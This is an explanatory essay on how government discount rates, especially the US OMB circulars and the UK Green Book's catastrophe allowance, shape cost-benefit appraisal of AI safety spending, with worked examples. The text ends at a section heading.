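# Government discount rates, catastrophe risk and the case for AI safety spending

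## What discounting does to a benefit that is distant or uncertain

Cost-benefit analysis is the standard method governments use to judge whether a programme is worth its cost. Analysts put a money value on each of the programme's effects and compare the benefits with the costs. Most programmes cost money now and bring benefits later, so analysts use discounting to compare a pound today with a pound in ten or fifty years. They reduce the value of each later benefit by a percentage, called the discount rate, for every year of delay. Governments publish official rates for their own departments, and these rates differ between countries and have changed, in some cases very recently.

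The choice of discount rate matters most for spending whose benefits are distant, uncertain or both. One example is AI safety spending, which funds research and oversight intended to stop advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm. Pandemic preparedness and nuclear waste disposal raise many of the same difficulties.

### Present value and the discount factor

The present value of a future benefit is the sum today that an analyst treats as equal to it. For a benefit B that arrives in t years, at a yearly discount rate r,

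present value = B / (1 + r)^t

The discount factor, 1/(1 + r)^t, is the weight on a benefit t years away. In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, a report for the British Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) multiply each year's expected net benefit (expected benefits minus expected costs) by this factor and add up the results. A programme passes if the total is above zero.

Here is what a benefit of 100 is worth today at two different rates:

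| Years until it arrives | At 2% | At 7% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 82 | 51 |
| 50 | 37 | 3 |
| 100 | 14 | 0.1 |

A benefit ten years away is worth 1.6 times as much at the lower rate as at the higher one. The ratio is 11 at fifty years and about 120 at a hundred. The choice of rate may therefore make little difference to the appraisal of a resurfaced road but decide the appraisal of a waste store.

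All the rates here are real, that is, net of inflation. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) tells analysts to remove general inflation from their figures before discounting. Discounting at the sum of the inflation rate and the discount rate gives a wrong answer.

### Where the rate comes from

Economists choose a discount rate in two main ways. They can base it on how society values consumption now against consumption later, which gives a social time preference rate, or on the return the money would have earned in private investment, which is the opportunity cost of capital.

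Discounting at the social time preference rate and discounting at the return on private investment can give opposite results for the same project. Suppose a project costs 100 today and returns 200 in twenty years. At a social time preference rate of 3%, the 200 has a present value of 111 and the project passes. If private investment earns 7%, the present value is 52 and the project fails. Greaves argues in *Discounting for climate change*, a survey of this literature, that these results are consistent because the two tests compare the project with different alternatives. The project is better than consuming the 100 now but worse than investing it at 7%, which would yield 387 by the same date. Whether the project is worth funding therefore depends largely on what the government would otherwise do with the money, and on whether the better investment is actually available.

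If society were already saving the right amount, the two rates would be equal. Greaves doubts that they are in practice, because private returns leave out costs and benefits to other people, but Freeman and Groom think economists commonly overstate the gap, particularly in current market conditions.

The usual formula for a social time preference rate is the Ramsey rule:

r = δ + μg

Here δ (delta) is pure time preference, the yearly discount on wellbeing simply because it comes later, and g is the yearly growth of consumption per person. Mu (μ) measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people grow richer. An extra pound is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much if μ is 1, and a quarter as much if μ is 2. If δ is 1%, μ is 1 and g is 2%, the discount rate is 1% + 1 × 2% = 3%.

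The derivation is short. Arrow, Cropper and colleagues (2012), in *How Should Benefits and Costs Be Discounted in an Intergenerational Context?*, imagine a planner who wants the largest discounted sum of wellbeing over time. The planner looks for the sum ε today that does as much good as one pound in year t. Write u′(c) for the wellbeing that one more pound brings to a person who consumes c. The two sums are equally good when

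u′(c₀) × ε = e^(−δt) × u′(c_t)

If u′(c) = c^(−μ), which is the halving-and-quartering pattern above, and consumption grows at the rate g, then ε = e^(−(δ + μg)t). This is a continuous-time discount factor with a discount rate of δ + μg.

Arrow and colleagues, thirteen economists with quite different views on climate policy, all accepted the formula as a useful framework but disagreed on the numbers to put into it. Some favoured treating δ and μ as ethical or policy choices (the "prescriptive" approach). Others favoured inferring them from market behaviour (the "descriptive" approach), although they conceded that even thirty-year bonds mostly reflect people's plans within their own lifetimes.

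In the figures that Greaves collects, the economist Nicholas Stern used δ = 0.1%, μ = 1 and g = 1.3%, for a discount rate of 1.4%, while William Nordhaus used δ = 1%, μ = 2 and g = 2%, for a rate of 5%. A benefit worth 100 a century from now is worth about 25 today at Stern's rate and less than 1 at Nordhaus's. Greaves attributes their dispute over how much to spend on climate change almost entirely to the difference in their discount rates.

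### Three reasons for marking down a future benefit

A single discount rate can hide several distinct reasons for caring less about a later benefit. In his 1983 essay *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, the philosopher Derek Parfit examined six such reasons and argued that analysts should judge each on its merits. The two that matter most here are that the people who receive the benefit will be richer and that it may never arrive. The δ in the Ramsey rule represents a third reason, simply that the benefit comes later.

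If a benefit is certain to arrive and will go to people exactly as rich as we are, any remaining discount is pure time preference, whose rate is written δ. Parfit thought pure time preference indefensible. At 5% a year, one death next year counts for as much as roughly 285 million deaths in 400 years (he wrote a billion, which is too high, but the error hardly affects his point). Greaves reports another argument against it, in which a woman called Sarah could live in this century or the next. Her life would go slightly better in the next, and nobody else would be affected. The later life is better for her and worse for no one, yet a positive δ can rank it lower.

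The main argument against treating all generations equally is that it could require enormous sacrifices from the present one. Greaves cites a calculation by Kenneth Arrow in which, on plausible-looking assumptions, a δ of zero would require people to save more than two thirds of their income for their successors. Parfit replied that a limit on sacrifice is a different principle from a discount rate. If we could prevent either a small catastrophe soon or a large one later, with the same sacrifice, a discount rate might give us a reason to prevent the small one, but the worry about sacrifice would not.

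The argument from wealth is less controversial, at least for ordinary consumption. Arrow and colleagues give an example in which growth of 1.3% a year for 200 years multiplies consumption per person by about 13 (they give 11). With μ = 1, an extra pound would then do a thirteenth of the good it does now. But this argument depends on growth. If people turn out no richer, it gives no reason to discount, and if they turn out poorer, it becomes a reason to give the later benefit more weight. It also fits some benefits badly, such as health, because a year of healthy life does not obviously do less good when the person living it is richer. Freeman and Groom would handle this by letting the money value of health rise over time and then discounting it like any other benefit.

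A benefit might also never arrive. The standard way to account for this is to calculate its expected value by multiplying each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. A 60% chance of a benefit of 100 has an expected value of 60. If the benefit is due in fifty years and the discount rate is 2%, its present value is 60 × 0.37, or about 22.

If the risk of losing the benefit is the same every year, adding that risk to the discount rate instead gives almost the same result. Suppose that every year there is a 1% chance of a catastrophe that would wipe out the benefit along with everything else. Economists call this yearly probability, given that no catastrophe has happened yet, a hazard rate. The chance of getting through fifty years is 0.99^50, or about 61%. Multiplying a benefit of 100 by that chance and then discounting at 2% gives a present value of 22.5, while discounting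 the full 100 at 3% gives 22.8.

Most doubts do not grow steadily with time. A research programme may have a 60% chance of finding anything useful, whether its results would matter in ten years or in fifty. Adding a percentage point to the discount rate approximates that doubt fairly well at fifty years, when it removes about 40% of the value, but at ten years it removes only about 9%. Parfit made the general point that predictions do not become less reliable at a fixed percentage per year.

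An official discount rate may reflect three reasons for valuing a future benefit less. The Ramsey rule accounts for the delay and for people's expected increase in wealth, and a government can add an allowance for a hazard that threatens every programme at once. The chance that a particular programme will fail belongs in its expected benefits. An analyst who multiplies the benefit by a 60% chance of success and then raises the discount rate "because the project is risky" has counted the same risk twice.

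Freeman and Groom argue that the rate should reflect only how far away a benefit is and how closely its size is tied to society's general prosperity, and that everything else should go into the estimate of the benefit itself. They object to the existing British allowance for catastrophe partly because it mixes existential risk, individual mortality and obsolescence in unspecified quantities. Tarsney goes further in *Does a Discount Rate Measure the Costs of Climate Change?*, concluding that for climate policy a discount rate is at best a poor proxy for the considerations behind it.

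### Putting a value on a lower risk of death

Much of the benefit of preventing a catastrophe is avoided deaths, which a cost-benefit analysis must express in money. The usual tool is the value of a statistical life. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to cut their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. The value of a statistical life is then $10 million. The OECD describes the same calculation for one person as dividing the amount they would pay by the change in risk, which here is $1,000 divided by 0.0001.

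People sometimes take "the value of a statistical life" to mean the value of a named individual's life, as Resources' *Rethinking the Value of a Statistical Life* notes. The US Environmental Protection Agency stresses that it puts no dollar value on individual lives and estimates only what people will pay for small reductions in risk. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes the two main sources of such estimates. Researchers either survey people or observe their behavior, such as how much they spend on smoke alarms and how much extra pay they require for dangerous work.

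*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies the tool to AI. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's US output per person (about $85,000). This is only a rough guide, because the underlying evidence mostly concerns risks of around 1 in 10,000, and people would run out of money if they kept paying in proportion to larger risks. Jones's full model allows for this by making each further dollar of safety spending harder to give up.

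An analyst must also decide whose deaths to count. A citizen-only appraisal counts only effects on the government's own citizens and residents. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so an American citizen-only appraisal of a global catastrophe leaves out roughly 96% of the people at risk, even though the same spending would protect them. An analyst can narrow the count further, to citizens who are already alive.

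### What AI safety spending buys

In an appraisal of this kind, AI safety spending buys a lower probability of a very large loss. Unlike spending on a bridge, it may have no visible result. Shulman and Thornley judge that a package of measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters would cut the risk of a global catastrophe over a decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. They explain the figure by imagining a vast number of worlds that resemble ours as far as we can tell from the evidence. The package prevents a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of these worlds, and may well prevent none in the rest.

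Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people out of a population below 9 billion, so each American's chance of dying if one occurs is at least 5/9. If the package cuts the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of American lives saved is 0.001 × 5/9 × 330 million, or a little over 180,000. The 0.1-point figure is a judgement, and halving it would halve the expected lives saved.

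The date of the loss is also uncertain. Jones places the danger at the end of a single period, which lasts ten years in the main case and five to twenty in the variations. When the possible dates are further apart, analysts should average the discount factors rather than the dates. Suppose a loss of 100 is equally likely to occur in ten years or in fifty. At 7%, the average present value of preventing it is 27, while discounting from the midpoint of thirty years gives 13. At 2%, the two figures are 60 and 55. At 7%, 94% of the value comes from the early date, so the case for spending depends almost entirely on how likely an early catastrophe is.

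## The American rules: Circular A-4, Circular A-94 and the rates in force

Both 2% and 7% have been official discount rates in the United States. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that reviews agencies' budgets and regulations, publishes its discounting rules in Circular A-4, which covers regulations, and Circular A-94, which covers federal programmes. Spending on AI safety research therefore falls under A-94, while a rule requiring AI developers to test their models falls under A-4.

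Some budget decisions are subject to neither circular. The version of A-94 now in force, OMB's *Circular No. A-94 Revised* (1992), exempts water projects, federal energy management, the purchase of commercial services, and programmes whose measurable costs and benefits last less than three years. Agencies must follow it in the analyses they send to OMB to support budget and legislative proposals, but OMB only suggests it for internal planning. Congress, which is outside the executive branch, can fund an AI safety institute without any such analysis.

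The exemption for water projects shows how much the choice of rules can matter. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers evaluates these projects at a rate that the Treasury calculates each year from long-term government bond yields. The fiscal 2025 rate was 3.00%. A benefit due in fifty years is worth almost seven times as much today at that rate as at 7%. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Discount Rates in the Economic Evaluation of U.S. Army Corps of Engineers*, critics want a water rate that better reflects the opportunity cost of capital, while others defend a lower rate for public investments with long-term benefits.

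### The 7% rate for spending programmes

Under the 1992 A-94, a cost-benefit analysis of a public investment must report its results using a 7% discount rate. OMB described this as roughly the pretax return on an average private investment "in recent years", which makes it an opportunity cost of capital. The reasoning is that public spending displaces private investment as well as consumption, so a programme should return at least as much as the investment it displaces.

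Suppose an AI safety programme costs $1 billion now and has an expected benefit of $4 billion in twenty years. At 7% the benefit has a present value of $1.03 billion, and the programme barely passes. But OMB also asks for a supplementary calculation that multiplies public spending by 1.25, because it estimated that each dollar of tax revenue costs the economy an extra 25 cents by distorting people's decisions. The cost then rises to $1.25 billion and the programme fails. At 2% the benefit would be worth $2.69 billion, and the programme would pass with or without the adjustment.

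Agencies should show how their results change at other rates, so they can report a 2% result alongside the 7% one. They can replace the 7% result only if OMB agrees to a different method, the shadow price of capital, which became central to the 2023 revision.

Much lower rates apply to cost-effectiveness analysis, in which the government has already decided to pursue a goal and wants the cheapest way to reach it. Agencies then use the Treasury's borrowing rates, which OMB (2026) puts at 1.1% for a three-year project, rising to 2.0% for projects of twenty years or more. The Treasury rates also apply to savings in the government's own costs. If a programme to protect federal computers from AI-assisted attacks lowered the government's repair bills, for example, an agency could discount those savings at the Treasury rate. It would still have to discount the benefits to the public at 7%, and it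 could use both rates only if it could divide the programme's costs between the two purposes. An agency can therefore use the low rates to choose between two AI safety programmes, but not to show that either is worth its cost.

### Two rates for regulations

OMB first issued Circular A-4 in 2003. It kept the 7% rate for regulations and added a 3% rate. The 7% rate represents the return on private investment, as in A-94. The 3% rate is a social time preference rate, which OMB based on the average inflation-adjusted yield of ten-year Treasury notes over the previous thirty years. Anyone can buy these notes, so their yield measures how much extra a saver can consume later, almost without risk, by consuming less now.

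The 7% rate suits a rule that mainly reduces business investment, and the 3% rate suits one that mainly raises consumer prices. A testing requirement might lead AI developers to build fewer data centres or to charge their customers more, and an agency would often not know which. It therefore reports results at both rates. These can conflict, as in the earlier example, where a project passed at 3% but failed at 7%.

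### How OMB arrived at 2%

OMB revised both circulars in November 2023. *Circular No. A-4* (2023) replaced the pair of rates with a default of 2%, derived as follows.

1. For 2003 to 2022, OMB took the yield on ten-year inflation-protected Treasury securities, whose payments rise with the consumer price index.
2. These securities were not available for the whole period, so for 1993 to 2002 it took the yield on ordinary ten-year notes and subtracted the yearly rise in the same index.
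3. The average over the thirty years was 1.7%.
4. OMB then added 0.3 percentage points to switch to a different measure of inflation, the personal consumption expenditure index. This index tends to rise more slowly than the consumer price index, so subtracting it leaves a higher real yield.

The result was 2.0%, which OMB planned to update every three years. The method was much the same as in 2003, so the fall from 3% to 2% mainly reflected lower interest rates. The new default rate applied to effects in the first thirty years, the length of the longest Treasury bond, and gradually declined for later effects.

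### What replaced the 7% rate

Bergeson & Campbell, an American law firm, attributes the removal of the 7% rate to advances in economics. One problem with basing the rate on private returns is that they include compensation for risks that may not matter to the public sector. Another is that some private profits come from market power, or from harm to others that the investor does not pay for, and so overstate the investment's value to society.

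Regulations still displace investment, and OMB wanted agencies to account for this in the costs and benefits themselves. Its preferred method used the shadow price of capital, which is the value today of all the consumption a dollar of investment eventually produces. An analyst uses this price to convert any gain or loss of investment into an equivalent amount of consumption, then discounts everything at the social time preference rate.

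Suppose a rule costs AI developers $1 billion, 40% of which would otherwise have gone into investment. If the shadow price of capital is 1.2, the cost to society is $600 million + 1.2 × $400 million, or $1.08 billion. The analyst compares this figure with the benefits discounted at 2%.

The shadow price raises the cost in this example by 8%, whenever the benefits arrive. Raising the discount rate from 2% to 7%, by contrast, removes 38% of the value of a benefit due in ten years and 91% of the value of one due in fifty. A higher discount rate is therefore a poor way to correct for investment lost at the start of a programme, because the size of the correction depends on how long the benefits take to arrive.

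The right shadow price is uncertain, and OMB suggested a range for agencies that had no better estimate. The range started at 1.0, which means no adjustment. That value would be correct if capital moved freely between countries, since foreign savings would then replace any American investment a rule displaced.

The 7% rate had also included a reward for bearing risk. In the 2023 text, OMB told agencies to account for risk by adjusting the value of the benefit to its certainty equivalent, the certain sum that a person would value the same as an uncertain outcome. OMB's example was fire insurance. Building owners pay more in premiums than they can expect to receive in claims, so protection from fire is worth more to them than the average loss.

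OMB also supplied a formula. Take someone with a 10% chance of losing half their income, and suppose that extra income loses value at the rate μ = 1.4, the figure OMB recommended for comparing gains to rich and poor people. As a share of current income, the certain income that they would accept in exchange for this gamble is

[0.1 × 0.5^(1 − 1.4) + 0.9]^(1/(1 − 1.4)) = 0.924

They would give up 7.6% of their income to remove the risk, about one and a half times the expected loss of 5%. OMB let agencies choose other values of μ for this purpose because estimates of people's aversion to risk vary.

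It follows that a rule is worth more if it helps most when people are otherwise badly off. OMB had noted in the 1992 A-94 that the link between a project's results and national income can matter more than how variable the results are. In the same text, OMB allows certainty equivalents in some cases and warns against changing the discount rate to reflect a particular project's special risks. Agencies can therefore still use certainty equivalents to adjust for risk, but the main result must use the 7% rate.

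### The dispute over a single low rate

OMB received 4,498 public comments on its draft of A-4, and an outside contractor selected nine peer reviewers. In a document explaining its decisions, OMB (2023) quoted a good deal of praise. Christina Romer, one of the reviewers, called the draft "exceptionally well researched and documented". David Autor and several co-signatories, who commented mainly on discount rates, distribution and risk aversion, thought the draft brought the guidance closer to modern economics. OMB chose these quotations to support its revision, but it also acknowledged that experts had raised concerns about particular parts.

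Cordes (2026), one of the peer reviewers, later published his objections in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*. He agreed that the default should be lower than 7% but thought the draft's figure of 1.7% was falsely precise and probably too low, because OMB's thirty years of data included a period when expansionary monetary policy had deliberately held down Treasury yields. He suggested a default of 3%, with 2% as a lower value and 4% or 5% as an upper one. A benefit of 100 due in fifty years is worth 37 today at 2%, 23 at 3% and 9 at 5%, so an agency following his advice would have reported a much wider range of results.

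Kenkel, another commenter, objected that the draft departed from standard cost-benefit practice in several areas, including discounting. Cordes agreed that the shadow price of capital was the right method in principle, but doubted that agencies would apply it consistently without more detailed examples. He also asked whether OMB was inviting agencies to use the Ramsey rule as an alternative, and noted that Britain had used it to arrive at a rate of 3.5%.

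OMB raised the default discount rate from 1.7% in the draft to 2.0% in the final text (Febrizio, Hay and Xie 2025, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). It attributed the increase to the different measure of inflation, and kept a single rate for the first thirty years on grounds of "simplicity, transparency, and tractability". Agencies that wanted to use another approach had to confer with OMB first.

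Cordes's point about monetary policy is reasonable, but later interest rates give little support to a default of 3%. OMB (2025) used a forecast real rate of 1.9% for ten-year Treasury notes, and its figure for 2026 is 1.6%. The thirty-year forecasts were 2.3% and 2.0%. Two years of forecasts cannot establish a long-run average, but they are closer to 2% than to 3%. His case for a range is stronger, because an agency that reports only one rate does not reveal whether its conclusion depends on that rate.

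### The return to the older rules

Executive Order 14192, which President Trump signed on 31 January 2025, ended the 2023 version of A-4. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* describes the order as reinstating the 2003 version, and reports that the Environmental Protection Agency changed the discount rate it tells its staff to use as a result. Febrizio and colleagues date OMB's rescission of the 2023 version to February. That version had applied to proposed rules since March 2024 but to most final rules only since the beginning of January 2025, so few rules can have gone through the whole process under it.

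A legal objection to this reversal is that a president cannot use an order to replace guidelines made under the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act of 2000 unless reviewers examine the replacement. The Act requires OMB to issue guidelines on how agencies measure the costs and benefits of regulations and to arrange independent peer review of them. OMB cited it as part of the legal basis for the 2023 text. The objection's main weakness is that the 2003 text went through peer review and public comment before OMB first adopted it, so the objection would be stronger against entirely new guidance. It also would not affect AI safety spending, because OMB issued A-94 under different statutes.

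On 8 April 2025, a separate OMB memorandum, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (2025), revoked the 2023 version of A-94 with immediate effect and restored the October 1992 text. The one-paragraph memorandum gives no reasons. It also revoked the appendix of discount rates for cost-benefit analysis, which was due for replacement in 2026 according to OMB's *Appendix D* (2023).

The 2023 A-94 is therefore no longer in force, and the rate for cost-benefit analysis of a federal programme is again 7%. In March 2026 OMB issued its yearly update of the Treasury rates, which will remain in effect until the end of December (OMB, *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs*, 2026). The notice and the accompanying memorandum both exclude regulatory analysis and cost-benefit analysis of public investment, so the update does not change the 7% rate.

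| What the agency is analysing | Rules | Real rate | Value today of $1 billion due in 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An AI safety programme with benefits to the public | A-94 (1992) | 7% | $258 million |
| A rule binding AI developers | A-4 (2003) | 3% and 7% | $554 million and $258 million |
| The cheapest way to reach a goal already chosen | A-94, Treasury rates for 2026 | 2.0% | $673 million |

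When OMB reinstated the 1992 circular, it also reinstated an estimate of private returns from more than thirty years ago. The 3% rate in A-4 is also out of date, since it came from Treasury yields up to the early 2000s.

### Whose benefits count

The American rules now in force come close to counting only citizens. In the 1992 A-94, OMB tells analysts to focus on benefits and costs to "the citizens of the United States" and to report foreign effects separately. The 2003 A-4 has almost the same instruction but adds residents. Cordes notes that the 2003 text did not forbid agencies to estimate benefits to foreigners. An agency may therefore report how many lives an AI safety programme would save abroad, but those lives do not count towards passing the main test.

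In 2023, OMB kept American citizens and residents as the usual focus of analysis. It told agencies to include effects that reach Americans indirectly, such as a foreign government's response to an American rule. It also allowed the main analysis to count foreigners living abroad in some situations, such as when foreign effects were a good proxy for domestic effects or national interests that were hard to measure, when a legal obligation required it, or when counting worldwide harm would encourage other countries to regulate. OMB gave greenhouse gases as an example. It had concluded in 2021 that nobody could separate their effects on Americans from their global effects with reasonable accuracy. An agency could have made a similar argument for AI regulation if it had evidence that other governments would follow.

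For a global catastrophe, the choice between counting only benefits to Americans and counting benefits to everyone can matter far more than the discount rate. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so if the harm falls evenly, counting everyone equally multiplies the benefit of preventing it by about 25. Lowering the discount rate from 7% to 2% multiplies the value of a benefit due in ten years by only 1.6.

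Commenters disagreed about how often a global count would be justified. The American Petroleum Institute and others called predictions of foreign reciprocity "extremely speculative" in many cases. A group of business organisations argued that other countries would often take advantage of American regulation without adopting any of their own. Another comment proposed counting foreign action only when a binding agreement required it. OMB replied that agencies should use the evidence in each case to judge whether other countries would reciprocate or free-ride, and that binding agreements were not the only useful evidence. It said agencies should assess the likely policies of foreign governments by the same standards they apply to those of American states.

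Several reviewers wanted to keep foreign effects out of the main analysis. Blomquist accepted that Americans might pay something for a global approach if it made international agreements more likely, but thought its value depended on uncertain negotiations and compliance. OMB rejected a fixed rule. It also rejected the idea that agencies could always estimate the domestic effect from America's share of world population or output, because such estimates can be inaccurate.

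Cordes proposed a compromise based on what Americans would pay to help people abroad. He cited research suggesting that they value a dollar of environmental benefit to foreigners at more than zero but less than a dollar. If they valued it at ten cents, and the same figure applied to a global catastrophe, the total benefit would be 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.1, or about 14% of the full global figure. That is still more than three times the citizen-only figure. The ten cents is only an illustration, but even modest concern for foreigners can change the result when they are most of the people at risk.

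### Catastrophic and irreversible harm

Both versions of A-4 mention very large or permanent losses, but neither gives agencies a special procedure for them. The 2003 version discusses irreversibility mainly as a reason to consider waiting. If an agency expects to learn more soon and a rule would impose unrecoverable costs, the agency should weigh the value of delay against the harm that might occur in the meantime. For AI regulation, this could support either waiting or acting early, since developers may be unable to recoup compliance spending and the harm from a catastrophe may be permanent.

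OMB was more direct in a 2023 footnote, where it told agencies that when a rule might prevent a catastrophe, they could consider the long-run effects on others, including future generations, as well as the effects on people harmed immediately. It also warned them not to shorten the period of analysis merely because later effects were uncertain. Agencies would still have had to find a way to value these effects, and OMB acknowledged that it is hard to find out what people would pay to avoid a risk that has no precedent or that falls mainly on others.

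The 2025 reversal removed that footnote along with the rest of the 2023 text. For AI safety spending, an agency now uses the general advice about uncertainty in the 1992 A-94. It bases its main result on expected values and may add a worst-case estimate if it explains why.

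## The British rules: the Green Book rate and its catastrophic-risk component

British government departments appraise both spending and regulation using one manual, the Green Book, whereas the United States has two circulars. The same discount rate therefore applies to a British AI safety research programme and to a British rule requiring developers to test their models. HM Treasury, the finance ministry, publishes the Green Book and has set the headline rate at 3% since October 2026. The rate was 3.5% for more than twenty years before that, and HM Treasury described one percentage point of it as an allowance for catastrophe.

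### Which decisions the Green Book covers and whose benefits count

Departments and arm's length bodies (public bodies, such as research funders, that work at some distance from ministers) must follow the Green Book when they develop proposals that involve significant public spending. They should also use it for regulation, according to HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013), a guidance page last updated on 28 October 2026. Its principles can also apply to taxes. The devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland have adopted it. A charity that bids for central government money may have to follow it too, so the rules can apply to a non-profit AI safety laboratory seeking a grant.

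The cost-benefit test alone does not decide funding, so a programme that narrowly fails it may still be funded. In the February 2026 edition of *The Green Book*, HM Treasury asks for a "balanced judgement" about value for money, which includes effects that analysts cannot price, the cost to the public sector and how benefits fall on different groups. Analysts should also calculate switching values, which show how far an assumption would have to change before an option stopped being worth its cost. For AI safety spending, the most useful switching value is the break-even risk reduction, the cut in the probability of catastrophe at which the programme's benefits equal its cost.

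HM Treasury defines the social value of a proposal as its value to "residents of the United Kingdom". Read literally, this includes a French citizen living in Leeds but not a British citizen living in Lyon. The American A-94, by contrast, refers only to citizens. The Treasury's note on the October update mentions only changes to discounting, so there is no reason to think this definition has changed.

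For a global catastrophe, counting only benefits to the domestic population matters even more in Britain than in the United States. UK residents make up a little under 1% of the world's population, so counting everyone equally would multiply the benefit by roughly 120, compared with about 25 for an American appraisal.

### How the old rate reached 3.5%

British discount rates go back to the early 1970s, when HM Treasury worried that nationalised industries were earning lower returns than private companies. The Green Book rate has a different basis. As Freeman and Groom point out, HM Treasury uses the Green Book to measure social value as welfare economics defines it, which favours a social time preference rate over the opportunity cost of capital. The ministry calculated that rate with the Ramsey rule and one extra term, L:

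r = δ + μg + L = 0.5% + 1 × 2% + 1% = 3.5%

The table adds the terms one at a time and shows what remains of a benefit of 100 that is due in thirty years.

| Term added | Percentage points | Rate so far | Value today of 100 due in 30 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pure time preference, δ | 0.5 | 0.5% | 86 |
| Growing wealth, μg | 2.0 | 2.5% | 48 |
| Catastrophic-risk component, L | 1.0 | 3.5% | 36 |

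The 3.5% rate had been in place since 2003, according to *The Social Discount Rate Shift*, a roundtable at the health consultancy York Health Economics Consortium. Under HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance*, it applied to the first thirty years of a programme, with lower rates for later effects. Most of the reduction in the value of future benefits came from the assumption that people would be richer. L, the catastrophic-risk component, then reduced the remaining value by a quarter.

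The growth figure was the oldest part of the calculation. HM Treasury had based its 2% figure on average growth in consumption per person between 1949 and 1999. Some departments had since begun to use a different growth rate to estimate future benefits, so a single appraisal could contain two inconsistent growth forecasts.

HM Treasury held that the wealth term, μg, should not apply to health. Removing its two percentage points from the standard 3.5% left a health rate of 1.5%, consisting of δ and L. A health benefit of 100 due in thirty years was worth 64 at that rate, against 36 for an ordinary benefit discounted at 3.5%. L made up two thirds of the health rate, so its meaning mattered a good deal for any programme whose main benefit was saving lives.

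### What L stood for

In the 2003 Green Book, L stood for the chance of an event so devastating that it would wipe out a project's returns. HM Treasury's examples included technical change that made a project obsolete early. By February 2026, its explanation also included people's own risk of dying and a small premium for systemic risk, which affects the whole economy. HM Treasury never divided the percentage point among these four components.

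An earlier review had left both the headline rate and the one percentage point for L unchanged. According to HM Treasury's *Environmental discount rate review conclusion*, the ministry asked academics to review the calibration of the 3.5% rate in 2018. Mark Freeman and Ben Groom wrote the resulting report with Michael Spackman of the London School of Economics. When the ministry commissioned another review in December 2025, it asked whether L still correctly accounted for "catastrophic" and "systemic" risk, according to Freeman and Groom.

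The four ingredients need different treatment. A single addition to the discount rate works reasonably well for a catastrophe that threatens every project at once, but the risk of obsolescence varies too much between projects. If a method for testing AI models has a 10% chance each year of becoming useless because the models have changed, its chance of still being useful after ten years is about 35%. An L of 1% takes only 9% off a benefit due in ten years, so an analyst who relied on L to cover obsolescence would greatly overstate the method's value. The same analyst might understate the value of a flood barrier, whose risk of obsolescence may be lower than L allows for.

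Mortality is a stranger thing to include in L. Roughly 1% of the British population dies each year, which alone could account for all of L. But a person's death does not usually end a project's benefit to society, because other people go on using the road or hospital. Deaths matter when a benefit can only go to particular people who are alive now, and an analyst can then allow for deaths when estimating how many of them will receive it.

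The premium for systemic risk reflects whether the benefit tends to arrive when people are doing well or badly, not whether the benefit survives. Since L combined this premium with catastrophe risk in unknown proportions, nobody could work out a yearly probability of catastrophe from it.

### The 2026 recalibration

The review that ended the 3.5% rate followed complaints about how the Green Book handled large investments. During a wider review of the Green Book in 2025, stakeholders told HM Treasury that the manual was poor at assessing "transformational change", and the ministry promised an independent review of the discount rate. Freeman and Groom had full authority over what they wrote, but HM Treasury could reject it. They surveyed stakeholders, held panels with academic experts, met officials who use the Green Book and re-estimated the terms of the Ramsey rule.

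They began with a risk-free rate, the rate for a benefit that is certain to arrive, and left L for later. These are the values that Freeman and Groom recommended:

| Term | Old value | Plausible range | New value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pure time preference, δ | 0.5% | 0% or 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Falling value of extra consumption, μ | 1 | 1 to 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Growth of consumption per person, g | 2% | 1% to 1.75% | 1.5% |
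| Rare-disaster adjustment, R | none | −1% to 0% | −0.5% |
| Risk-free rate, δ + μg + R | 2.5% | | 1.875% |

Freeman and Groom kept the existing value of δ. Some of the approaches to welfare they considered require a δ of zero and deal with fairness between generations separately, while others allow a positive value. Good evidence about what the public wants is scarce, and they relied partly on expert opinion.

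The case for assuming lower growth was easier to make, because 1.5% is close to the long-term assumptions of the Office for Budget Responsibility, the independent official forecaster, and to Bank of England data on consumption growth over the past fifty years.

The old μ of 1 was at the bottom of the range that recent British evidence supports. Analysts using the Green Book also applied a very similar parameter, set at 1.3, to give more weight to the poor when comparing benefits to rich and poor people today. Freeman and Groom proposed 1.25 for both parameters. An extra pound would then count 2.4 times as much for someone with half another person's income, whether the two live at the same time or decades apart.

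The changes to μ and g almost cancel out. With growth at 2%, raising μ to 1.25 increases the risk-free rate from 2.5% to 3%. Cutting growth to 1.5% then lowers it to 2.375%, an eighth of a percentage point below where it started. Nearly all of the remaining fall comes from the new allowance for rare disasters.

A chance of disaster lowers the risk-free rate because a pound is worth more to people who have lost a great deal. Suppose there is a 1 in 150 chance that consumption will halve next year, and that otherwise it will be slightly higher than expected, so that the average is unchanged. With μ at 1.25, an extra pound does 2.4 times as much good after the disaster as it would without one. Averaged over both outcomes, a certain pound next year is worth about 0.5% more than it would be without the risk, so the discount rate for certain benefits should be about half a percentage point lower.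 The risk also gives people a reason to save more, which economists call precautionary saving.

Freeman and Groom gave a range of zero to one percentage point for this adjustment, and their ranges for the other terms are also wide. The lowest values together give a risk-free rate of 0%, and the highest give a little over 3.1%. A benefit of 100 due in thirty years is worth 100 today at the lowest rate and 40 at the highest. The terms are unlikely to all be at the same end of their ranges, but the formula clearly cannot fix the rate to three decimal places. Freeman and Groom acknowledge this, calling their 1.875% a pragmatic judgement and advising HM Treasury not to take the Ramsey rule too literally.

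### How 1.875% became 2%

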